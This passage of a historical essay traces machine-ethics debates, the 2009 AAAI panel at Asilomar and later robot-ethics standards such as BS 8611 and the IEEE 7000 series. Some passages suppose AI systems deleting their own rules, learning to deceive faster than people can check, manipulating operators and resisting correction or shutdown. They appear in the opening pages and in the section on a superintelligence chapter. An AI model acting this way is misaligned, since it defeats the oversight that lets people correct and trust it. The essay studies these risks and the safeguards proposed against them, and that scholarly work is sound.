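Rules added from outside, like Asimov's, would be obstacles to a machine with a different goal. It could delete the rules from its program or build another machine without them. Clarke's Procreation Law forbids building such a machine, but the first machine could delete that law too. If designers put a rule inside the goal instead, they have to define "harm" and "human being", and Clarke had shown how hard that is. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) had already proposed giving a machine friendly goals of its own instead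 of trying to restrain a hostile one.

Muehlhauser and Helm also distrusted programs that learn ethics from examples, such as Guarini's neural network. They retold a story about an army that trained a network to recognise tanks in a forest. The network did well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, but learning programs do make this kind of mistake. A superintelligence would also create situations unlike any in its training.

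Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines whose values were stable and, if possible, mathematically proven to be safe. They did not want what Moor had called a full ethical agent, with a person's consciousness and free will, because people make moral mistakes by their own standards, and a very powerful machine that deliberated like a person might do so too.

These objections are strongest against anyone who expects a short list of rules to control a superintelligence. The Andersons had not claimed that for MedEthEx, which advises on a single medical dilemma. The point about obstacles also depends on how the machine works. Weld and Etzioni's planner has no separate drive to overcome its constraints, because a sequence of actions that breaks one doesn't count as a plan. Such a machine would be more likely to fail through a badly worded constraint or a wrong description of the world than by planning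 to remove its rules.

The two communities overlapped somewhat. Muehlhauser and Helm cited Bringsjord and colleagues in support of making a machine's goals explicit. They also quoted the remark by Moor, one of the editors of the book that printed their chapter, that more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics. Boyles (2018) later defended machine ethics in *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, relating it to the problem of whether human values would survive the arrival of superhuman machines.

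### Two hopeful views

J. Storrs Hall, the AI researcher whom Veruggio had quoted alongside Joy, thought machines might become more moral than people. Part of his evidence was that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this may result from how human brains and societies work, and so is weak evidence about machines. Their reply seems right, because clever people have more to lose by going to prison, while a machine may have nothing to lose.

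Hall also made a better argument, that people can reward AI systems, while they are still weak, for adopting good dispositions that others can check. If people keep checking as the systems improve, the dispositions may survive until the systems are too strong to punish. Yampolskiy and Fox agreed that engineers might be able to inspect a machine's source code in a way nobody can inspect a person, though deep learning has made such checks harder. If a machine learned to deceive faster than people learned to check, it would only look benevolent, and that false reassurance could be worse than none.

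The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people shouldn't care much what robots want, as long as robots obey the law and trade for what they want. He thought even robots far more capable than people might respect human property, because they would use the same law to keep peace among themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox answered that a superintelligence stronger than the state could ignore punishment and would need nothing that people could offer.

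The disagreement is mainly about whether one machine gets far ahead of all the others. Hanson assumed many robots that need protection from each other, while the six-step argument is simplest with only one machine. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledged they had considered a single machine for simplicity, and thought several competing machines might be even less predictable.

### Twenty-five researchers and a meeting at Asilomar

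Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the AAAI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. In its instructions, the AAAI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the writings of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who expected an AI "singularity", after which the future would be very hard to predict.

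The panel had 25 members, including the chairs, and nearly all were computer scientists. Oren Etzioni had written the paper on the First Law with Weld, and Milind Tambe and Diana Spears had also published on versions of Asimov's laws. Margaret Boden, another member, signed the British principles a year later. Other members included Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team that built the self-driving car Stanley. The panel included none of the writers on existential risk described above.

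The members divided into three subgroups:

- David McAllester led the one on the pace of progress, concerns and control.
- Milind Tambe's originally had the task of examining "potentially disruptive advances", but the final summary describes a subgroup on shorter-term challenges.
- David Waltz led the one on ethical and legal questions.

After months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the panelists met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on precautions for gene splicing. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they chose the site mainly for its beauty, but also for this association. They stressed that the biologists had recently halted some of their experiments and needed to act quickly, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful" progress that many researchers found disappointingly slow.

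### What the panel concluded

According to Horvitz and Selman's interim report of August 2009, the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on control recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It wanted people to focus more on the benefits of AI and on problems they could already work on.

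The panel's members shared a sense that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Weld and Etzioni had asked for similar work in 1994, and supporting it doesn't require a belief in superintelligence. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish different kinds of acceleration. They expected this work to clarify how likely each kind was and what risks it would bring.

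The other subgroups discussed problems familiar to the roboticists, including who is liable for an autonomous system's mistakes and what happens when machines appear to care about people. They wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly to a person, as Murphy and Woods recommended that summer. The panel warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to build malicious software that studies its victims for a long time and acts secretly. It knew of no such case but advised researchers to prepare defences before one occurred.

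The chairs and six panel members presented these results at an AI conference in Pasadena on 15 July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The press coverage was less reassuring than the panel had intended. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" and a *New Scientist* article about the worst that could happen.

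### The missing rationale

Horvitz and Selman wrote that the public should hear the scientists' reasons, but they gave hardly any in their report. The closest they came was the remark about slow progress. Slow progress was a reasonable basis for thinking that superhuman machines were not about to arrive, but it concerns only the timing of the first two steps in the argument. Even there, it is weak evidence against an explosion, which by definition would follow a period of slower progress. The panel published no answer to Omohundro's claim about goals and resources or to Bostrom's about paperclips.

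The members may have discussed these questions in detail at Asilomar, and they knew far more than most of their critics about how difficult it was to make AI work. But without knowing the panel's reasons, outsiders could only trust its authority, and people who work in a field may be slow to believe that it is dangerous. A reader who took the risk seriously came across the report later and could find nothing the panel had published to justify its confidence.

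The chairs' summary appeared again in a 2012 book, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), with two replies. The final report had still not come out. In one reply, Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the panel's caution reflected frustration that the big breakthrough had never come. He expected one from brain-inspired research and gave "deep machine learning" as an example. A deep network won the ImageNet challenge that same year. Arel warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

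Vinge was friendlier to the panel. He agreed that better collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought that this, together with continued discussion, was the best way to ensure a good outcome. He added that the singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster, and that more and more people would work on it for happy reasons.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky took up the problem of definition. He treated an explosion as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. This return is a more general form of the k in the earlier example. He called the subject an open problem, so even a leading believer in the hypothesis agreed that it needed the work some panel members had requested.

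### Why opinion changed

About five years after Asilomar, Selman recalled the panel's views in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk. Its members had seen no great urgency, and warnings from outside the field had seemed too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

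Selman's main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning programs that relied on some other source for a description of their surroundings. Even Stanley, the car Thrun's team raced in 2005, drove more or less "blind". Once perception worked, engineers could use those older methods in the real world. Selman admitted that the field hadn't predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

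His account suggests that the panel's confidence had depended largely on the pace of progress, since faster progress was enough to change people's minds without a new argument about goals or resources.

Selman saw no agreement on what to do next. The biologists of 1975 could ban certain experiments and contain others, but AI researchers can't easily restrict face recognition or self-driving software, which has many peaceful uses. He preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI program that monitors it. The panel had called for research on the first of these, known as verification.

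Russell and colleagues called their research agenda a natural continuation of the panel. They wrote it with help from people at a conference in January 2015, and the AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed it. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. Russell and colleagues argued that safety research is worthwhile even if AI is unlikely to surpass people soon, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. They also separated verification (whether engineers built the system right) from validity (whether they built the right system). The pleasure machine could pass verification and still lack validity.

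Horvitz followed up the panel with the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Stanford University agreed to host in 2014. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) proposed 18 topics, including loss of control. He wanted researchers to ask whether a dangerous superintelligence was possible, how it might arise, and what could prevent it. He was more open to the possibility here than the panel had been when it advised reassuring the public, though he still expected delays in using AI to do more harm than the dangers some people feared.

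The first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), shows that many experts had not changed their minds. It found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Five of its 17 panellists, including Etzioni and Tambe, had belonged to the AAAI panel, as had four members of the committee that supervised them. The 2016 panel studied life in a typical North American city up to 2030, so it had little reason to examine superintelligence closely. But it also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, and a 15-year forecast cannot support such a strong claim.

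### Measuring the pace

Researchers have since begun to measure some of what the 2009 panel discussed. In March 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had doubled roughly every seven months.

That growth is fast, but it isn't by itself evidence of Good's mechanism, in which AI helps to design better AI. More computing power and more researchers can also produce such growth.

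Slow progress in AI reassured the AAAI panel in 2009, but progress has since sped up, so that reason for reassurance no longer holds. Whether a machine will resist correction or compete with people for resources depends on the goals it acquires and how well its makers can check them, so faster progress alone doesn't show that it will.

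## What passed into later standards

BSI, Britain's national standards body, published the first standard on robot ethics in 2016, and the IEEE followed with a series of its own. These standards contain many ideas that engineers had discussed years before, but similarity doesn't prove influence. The Genoa Roadmap and a later IEEE standard both favour a recorder like an aircraft's black box, but both may have taken the idea directly from aviation. The evidence is stronger if the same person worked on both texts, or if the later one cites the earlier one or repeats its wording.

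### A guide to ethical hazards

Alan Winfield helped to write both BSI's standard, BS 8611, and the principles that the British workshop drew up in 2010. Bryson, who also helped to write the principles, attended two or three of the BSI meetings as an observer. A trade-press guide, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reports that one clause of the standard draws on the principles. The standard's wording also matches that of the principles. ProcessOnline's *Official standard for robot ethics released* quotes the standard's opening principles, which include "Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents" and a rule that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans. As quoted there, the rule lacks the 2010 exception for national security, which Winfield had been unhappy with.

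BS 8611 adds a method to the principles. Engineers already look for things that could physically hurt someone, judge how likely and how serious the harm is, and then reduce the risk. The standard extends this to ethical harm, which covers damage to people's psychological well-being, to society and to the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. The ethical risk is the probability of harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. For example, if a companion robot tells its owner that it misses her, the hazard is the false impression of affection, and the harm might be that she stops seeing her friends. The risk depends partly on how many hours a day she spends with the robot.

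Winfield explains in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* that the 2016 edition lists 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction, loss of privacy and loss of jobs. A table gives each hazard's risk, ways to reduce it, and ways to check that they work. In one entry, the hazard is that a robot trusts the wrong person, so that someone malicious or incompetent controls it. The designer should build in a model of who may appropriately control the robot, then check it by verifying the software and consulting experts. This is similar to Murphy and Woods's earlier proposal that robots respond to people according to their roles, but the similarity alone doesn't show that the proposal influenced the standard.

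Under the standard, a robot's ethical risk should also be no higher than that of a person doing the same job. Arkin had proposed a similar comparison with soldiers, as had Lin and colleagues, and the comparison is just as hard to apply here. Designers and operators should be able to identify how each learning robot has changed, because two identical robots may learn different things. This would help accident investigators, but it doesn't settle who is to blame for what the robot learned.

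BS 8611 is guidance, and companies may not claim to comply with it. A new edition replaced the 2016 edition on 27 March 2023, according to the catalogue entry for BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) lists changes to the table of hazards and to the clauses on ethical guidelines and on checking, which should make ethical risks easier to identify.

### A robot teddy bear

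Winfield and Winkle (2020) tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear that recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It has cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs on remote computers, and motors that let it shuffle and crawl. Parents can also use it to mind a child remotely, watching, listening and speaking through it.

Winfield and Winkle rated each risk as high, medium or low and proposed a design change. Their tables don't include checks, so the last column below adds some of the kind BS 8611 suggests, such as user trials and software tests.

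| Hazard | Risk | Level | Change to the design | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | The bear says it needs to sleep | Measure playing time in a trial |
| Deception | She believes it has feelings for her | Medium | The chatbot avoids language that suggests feelings | Search test conversations for such language |
| Over-trust by the child | She can't tell whether her parents are listening | High | The bear announces the child-minder mode and uses the parents' own voices | Ask children in a trial who can hear them |
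| Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on the bear to mind her | High | Remove the child-minder function | Confirm that nobody can watch remotely |
| Weak security | Hackers control the bear and its cameras | High | Strong encryption and passwords | Hire someone to try to break in |
| No record of events | Nobody can investigate an accident | High | A secure data recorder in the bear | Reconstruct a staged accident from the record |

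In the third row, a girl might tell the bear a secret while her parents are listening, though she would never tell them. She might also confide in it when they aren't there, hoping they will hear something she is too embarrassed to say to them directly. A trial could show whether children notice the change of voice. But Winfield and Winkle point out that there is no agreed measure of over-trust, and that the risk may differ between cultures. They advise designers to test with a wide range of people and get help from psychologists.

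The two academics would eliminate the third hazard by removing the bear's child-minder function altogether. This is much firmer than the Genoa Roadmap, which had only recommended that psychologists monitor children who had robot toys. It is also an easy decision when the product is imaginary, since a manufacturer might have planned to sell the bear mainly on that function.

Two of their changes conflict. A bear that says it needs to sleep uses the kind of language that designers should avoid under the second row, and the British group had specifically worried about makers telling people that a toy has needs. The bear could say instead that playtime is over. Winfield and Winkle handle the conflict between privacy and the recorder better than the Roadmap did. Data sent over the internet would be deleted straight after use, and the recorder would keep only the last few hours, inside the bear.

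The assessment clearly draws on the earlier debate. Winfield and Winkle cite Sharkey and Sharkey's article on robot nannies for the risk of addiction, and Feil-Seifer and Matarić's article from the 2011 special issue for the parents' over-reliance. They also report that BS 8611 did not list weak security or missing records as hazards. The Roadmap had recommended a recorder and protection against tampering ten years before the standard came out, so BSI's working group evidently didn't use the Roadmap as a checklist.

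### Physical safety

Winfield and Winkle also considered that someone might trip over RoboTed or that its battery might overheat. For many robots, an ordinary safety standard covers these hazards. ISO, the international standards organisation, published one for personal care robots, ISO 13482, in 2014. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that the standard covers mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them, but not toys or medical robots. The hazards it addresses include a robot's movements, battery charging, wrong decisions by the robot, and people failing to notice the robot.

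If a robot helps an old woman out of her chair, ISO 13482 is relevant to the risk that it drops her. Under BS 8611, designers should also consider whether the experience frightens or humiliates her, and whether she sees fewer people because of it. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) finds that ISO 13482 does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety.

Veruggio ended his list of milestones in roboethics with ISO 13482. The standard mattered for the robots he had written about, but its place on his list does not show that roboethics influenced it, since engineers had been writing safety standards for machines long before the Sanremo symposium.

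### The people behind Ethically Aligned Design

In April 2016, the month BS 8611 came out, the IEEE's standards association launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. More than a hundred people contributed to the first draft of its report, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which was released for public comment that December. By early 2019, over a thousand volunteers had worked on the report in 13 committees, according to Winfield.

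Many of the initiative's members had taken part in the earlier discussions. Raja Chatila, who chaired it, had been president of the Robotics and Automation Society in 2014 and 2015. Ronald Arkin sat on the executive committee with Greg Adamson, the president of the Society on Social Implications of Technology, so the roboticists were now working formally with the IEEE's own critics of technology. Winfield co-chaired the committee on general principles. The committee on building values into machines included Wendell Wallach; Van der Loos, who had co-edited the 2011 special issue; and Edson Prestes, now a co-chair of the Technical Committee on robot ethics. Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro worked on autonomous weapons with Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell. Joanna Bryson and Arkin led a new committee on machines that detect or imitate emotions, whose members included Matthias Scheutz and Robert Sparrow.

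The draft's citations give a little evidence of whose ideas the other members accepted, which a list of members does not show. Its notes on values in machines cite Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, research by Peter Kahn on how people classify robots, and a study of Japan's special zones for testing robots. Atsuo Takanishi, who spoke at the first roboethics workshop in 2005, co-wrote that study.

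Some of the advice is also familiar. Engineers should be able to trace what a system computed before it did something dangerous, much as a flight recorder allows. People who design, build, test and use a system remain responsible for its errors, even if it contains a deep network they don't fully understand. They should use such components only with "extraordinary caution", which is close to what the ACM's code required two years later. Several groups could have reached these conclusions separately, so the similarity alone doesn't show that one borrowed from another.

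The 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, people's control over their data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence. The list is about as abstract as the Roadmap's thirteen. The important difference is that the IEEE also asked each committee to propose standards, so someone had to turn at least some of the principles into requirements. The report is not the IEEE's official position and, like an article in an IEEE magazine, carries a notice that the opinions are those of its authors.

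### The missing chapter on superintelligence

The 2016 draft had a chapter on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task at least as well as a person. Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah led the committee that wrote the chapter. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Mallah directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute, which also works on existential risk. The committee included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2009, and Roman Yampolskiy.

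The writers on existential risk had therefore gained a place inside a professional body. Their chapter cites Omohundro and Bostrom on why very capable systems might protect themselves and acquire resources. It recommends that researchers:

- study how systems with badly specified goals go wrong
- build tools for understanding a system's reasoning
- test dangerous systems in secure environments
- make systems "corrigible", so that they don't resist people who want to change them or switch them off

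The committee also warned that safety may be hard to add later, and compared this to how the C programming language stores text. To save memory, its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Attackers have exploited the resulting weakness ever since. The committee concluded that a system should be safe even if its restrictions fail. A machine that would manipulate its operators if its actions weren't limited doesn't meet this standard. Muehlhauser and Helm had made a similar objection to rules added from outside.

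The chapter recommends that organisations building very capable systems have review boards of impartial experts, which would meet when a system greatly exceeded expectations, improved itself rapidly or resisted correction. It also recommends that researchers who think their laboratory is ignoring good safety practice be able to tell others in the field without fear of retribution.

The chapter was still in the second version, but not in the 2019 edition. According to the IEEE acknowledgements, the chapters from the committees on superintelligence, autonomous weapons and extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality) could not be included "for timing reasons". They could appear later if they completed their review and the IEEE accepted them. Timing may have been the only reason, but the finished report lacked the two subjects on which engineers had disagreed most. The editors of the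 2011 special issue had also postponed military robots. None of the 14 standards the initiative had started by 2019 was specifically about weapons or superintelligence, although one on fail-safe design is related to both.

### Turning values into requirements

The first of these standards, IEEE 7000, came out in 2021. It describes a process for designing a system around the values of the people it affects. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe the steps. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Till Winkler was a member. One of their examples is a fashion shop that wants to track where its older customers are inside the building. The process works roughly like this:

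1. **Prepare.** Management commits time and money, and invites a wide range of stakeholders. A "Value Lead", who knows both ethics and engineering, guides the work but isn't solely responsible for the ethics.
2. **Ask.** The team and the stakeholders consider what good and harm the system would do if many people used it, how it would affect users' characters in the long run, and which of their own principles they want to preserve. The questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. Where the local culture has another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a question from that too.
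3. **Group.** The team sorts the answers under core values. Customers might value helpfulness, which here means reaching an assistant quickly and finding their way around. The team then adds what they have left out, since few customers will think of every part of privacy that the law protects.
4. **Rank.** Executives and stakeholder representatives put the values in order. They consider whether the system is good for society, whether it treats people merely as a means, and whether the company can commit to the ranking in its business. They also have to consider existing ethical guidelines, so privacy stays high on the list even if the customers care more about helpfulness.
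5. **Specify.** The team turns each value into requirements. For privacy, customers must be able to consent easily, with information that a layperson can understand at once. For helpfulness, the shop must employ enough people to respond when customers press the help button.
6. **Protect.** For each requirement, the team looks for threats that could stop the system from meeting it, and designs a control against each one. For example, if customers might agree without noticing that the app tracks them, tracking could stay off until they switch it on. For riskier systems, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is.
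7. **Record.** A "Value Register" links every control to the value it serves. After the release, the company checks whether customers actually get the benefits, and repeats the analysis if they don't.

This is much more useful to an engineer than a list of principles, because it leads to things a programmer or manager can do. Spiekermann and Winkler think that lists can even mislead. Students who had read a list before they analysed the shop chose privacy as the main ethical issue, while students who visited the shop and talked to older customers chose helpfulness. But the groups seem to have differed in both the list and the visit, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

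According to Spiekermann and Winkler, IEEE 7000 owes more to computer ethics than to roboethics. They built on value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman developed, and they cite Friedman and Kahn's later work on human values in design. They credit people in computer ethics with the idea of treating values as something at risk, citing Donald Gotterbarn, who had led the work on the joint ACM and IEEE code. They cite none of the roboethics documents from Sanremo or Genoa.

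### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, also from 2021, sets requirements for the system itself. Winfield chaired the working group. The standard clearly draws on the British principle that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, which *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) quotes at the start of its definition of transparency. The standard goes well beyond that principle, defining a system as transparent if it or its designers give people honest information about the causes of what it does, in a form they can understand.

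An engineer who repairs a robot needs different information from the person who lives with it. The standard therefore has a separate scale for each of five groups, from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most achievable. A system meets a level if it demonstrably has a certain property. Well-designed systems generally already met level 1 in 2021, while some higher levels required methods that researchers were still developing. The table gives examples for a care robot.

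| Group | A basic form of transparency | A more demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The robot can answer "why did you do that?" | It can answer "what would you do if I fell down?" |
| Public and bystanders | People are unlikely to mistake it for anything but a machine | It also warns them about the data it records |
| Safety certifiers | Documents show how the maker tested it | They can also see its source code and repeat the tests |
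| Accident investigators | A record shows what happened before the accident | It also shows how the robot made its decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The maker has a certified system for managing quality | The maker has also assessed the robot's ethical risks |

Because the scales are separate, a robot can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a robot that talks pleasantly about its actions but keeps no record of them would satisfy its owner until an accident, such as dropping her, had to be investigated. Under the standard, not every explanation counts as transparency.

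For the last group, Winfield and colleagues suggest an assessment that follows BS 8611, so the British standard's influence on the IEEE's is documented. The origin of the black box is harder to trace. Winfield and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed an "ethical black box" in 2017. Winfield already knew of the Genoa Roadmap, which had recommended such a recorder, because he had told a parliamentary inquiry in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Alan Winfield* that it was the first European work on the ethics of robots. But his articles compare the ethical black box to the recorders in aircraft, which probably inspired both proposals.

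The working group considered likely advances in the near and medium term but left out artificial general intelligence and conscious machines. The Roadmap had restricted its scope in almost the same way with its ten-year limit.

### A vocabulary for ethical robots

Clarke had complained that nobody could define "harm" or "human being" for a robot. IEEE 7007, another 2021 standard, addresses part of this problem with an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines terms and their relations so that people and programs use them the same way. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that it contains concepts at different levels of abstraction, with definitions, axioms and examples of use.

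Axioms in such a vocabulary might state that every care robot has an operator and that every patient is a person. A program could then infer that a record with no operator is incomplete, or that a rule about persons also covers patients. Bringsjord and colleagues would have needed formulas of this kind for their hospital robots. But a definition of "patient" doesn't help a camera recognise one. Sharkey raised the same objection to the rule "if civilian, do not shoot".

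IEEE 7007 has the most direct organisational link to the roboticists. The Robotics and Automation Society sponsored it, and Edson Prestes chaired its working group. The society's members had already written a general ontology for robotics, which the IEEE published in 2015. IEEE 7007 therefore came partly from their technical work on robot knowledge and partly from the debate on ethics.

It is also the closest of these standards to machine ethics. In their survey of that field, Winfield and colleagues describe *Ethically Aligned Design* and the 7000 series as ways to build what Moor called implicit ethical agents, machines designed to avoid bad outcomes. Hardly anything in the series would help an engineer certify a robot that weighs one duty against another, as MedEthEx did.

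### Who uses them

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in 2022, which suggests that other standards experts thought it sound. There is less evidence about companies, though Spiekermann and Winkler describe several case studies. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the service could harm people's values and 63 ways it could promote them, but the company had already fixed its business purpose and its managers were reluctant to change it. The technical head of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method changed 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, and that he would "definitely use it again".

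The University of the West of England cites two more examples of Winfield's influence. UNI Global Union, a federation of over 650 trade unions, made the ethical black box one of its ten principles for AI, and the company Sastra Robotics refers to the IEEE initiative in its ethics statement. Researchers have also used IEEE 7001. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which one version of a service robot gave people more information, following the standard's requirements for users and bystanders.

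These examples show that people read the standards and sometimes work with them. Most come from people who helped write the standards or from their employers, and a company can post a statement on its website with little effort. None shows that a robot harmed fewer people because its makers followed a standard. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), an earlier article by Spiekermann and Winkler, acknowledged that nobody knew whether the approach would succeed.

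Winfield expected standards to be adopted in four ways. Licensing authorities could require a standard for dangerous systems, and governments could require their suppliers to follow one. Companies might also use a standard to attract customers, and engineers bound by a code of ethics might press their employers to adopt one. Only the first two ways would force a reluctant company to comply.

### A good process and a bad product

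IEEE 7000 describes how a company should work, so a company could follow every step and still sell something harmful. It could consult parents about RoboTed, rank their values, record every decision, and still keep the child-minder function because it was essential to the business. The ranking step lets managers make that choice. AECL's safety analysis for the Therac-25 also reassured people without making the machine safer.

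*IEEE 7010* (2020), on a related standard for measuring well-being, explains that following an industry standard can show good faith and reduce a company's liability. This rewards careful companies, but it might also protect companies that focused mainly on the paperwork.

Defenders of IEEE 7000 can point out that its requirements may include measurable thresholds, which can be tested in the finished product. If the shop promises that customers will understand its consent form, a tester can check by asking them. This defense works only if the threshold is demanding, and the company sets the threshold. The Value Register is probably more useful because it records who chose what and why. In the Therac-25 case, it would have reduced Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, provided that investigators could obtain it.

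Another reply is to test the product directly, as IEEE 7001 does. However, it tests only transparency, and a robot can be transparent about doing something bad. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) argues that no single transparency standard can serve everybody, and that one would probably favour the people who build the systems. The five scales of IEEE 7001 partly answer this objection, but they don't address another risk the article raises, that people may think the problem is solved once they have something called a transparency rule.

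The 2016 draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* proposed an independent international body to check whether products meet ethical criteria, both at release and as they change in use. Its example was Jibo, a companion robot advertised as able to watch children, although no organisation could approve or limit it. The IEEE had started a certification programme by 2019. But *Who Owns The Robot?* reports that potential users of well-being robots still wanted to know how they could tell that a robot was safe, and that auditing services are more limited for robots than for other AI.

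### European law

All these standards remain voluntary in 2026. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Only the European standards organisations can write harmonised standards, at the request of the European Commission. BS 8611 and the IEEE 7000 series don't have this status, though European committees can borrow from them.

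Several of the Act's rules resemble what the engineers proposed. Companies must generally make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, as the British group wanted for robots. High-risk systems must automatically record events, like the Roadmap's black box. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, an exception similar to the one in the British rule on weapons. Lawmakers had many other sources, including data protection and product safety law, so these resemblances are not evidence that the Act drew on the engineers' proposals. A company that sold RoboTed in Europe could use BS 8611 to look for hazards and IEEE 7001 to plan its explanations, but it would still have to show separately that the bear complied with the law.
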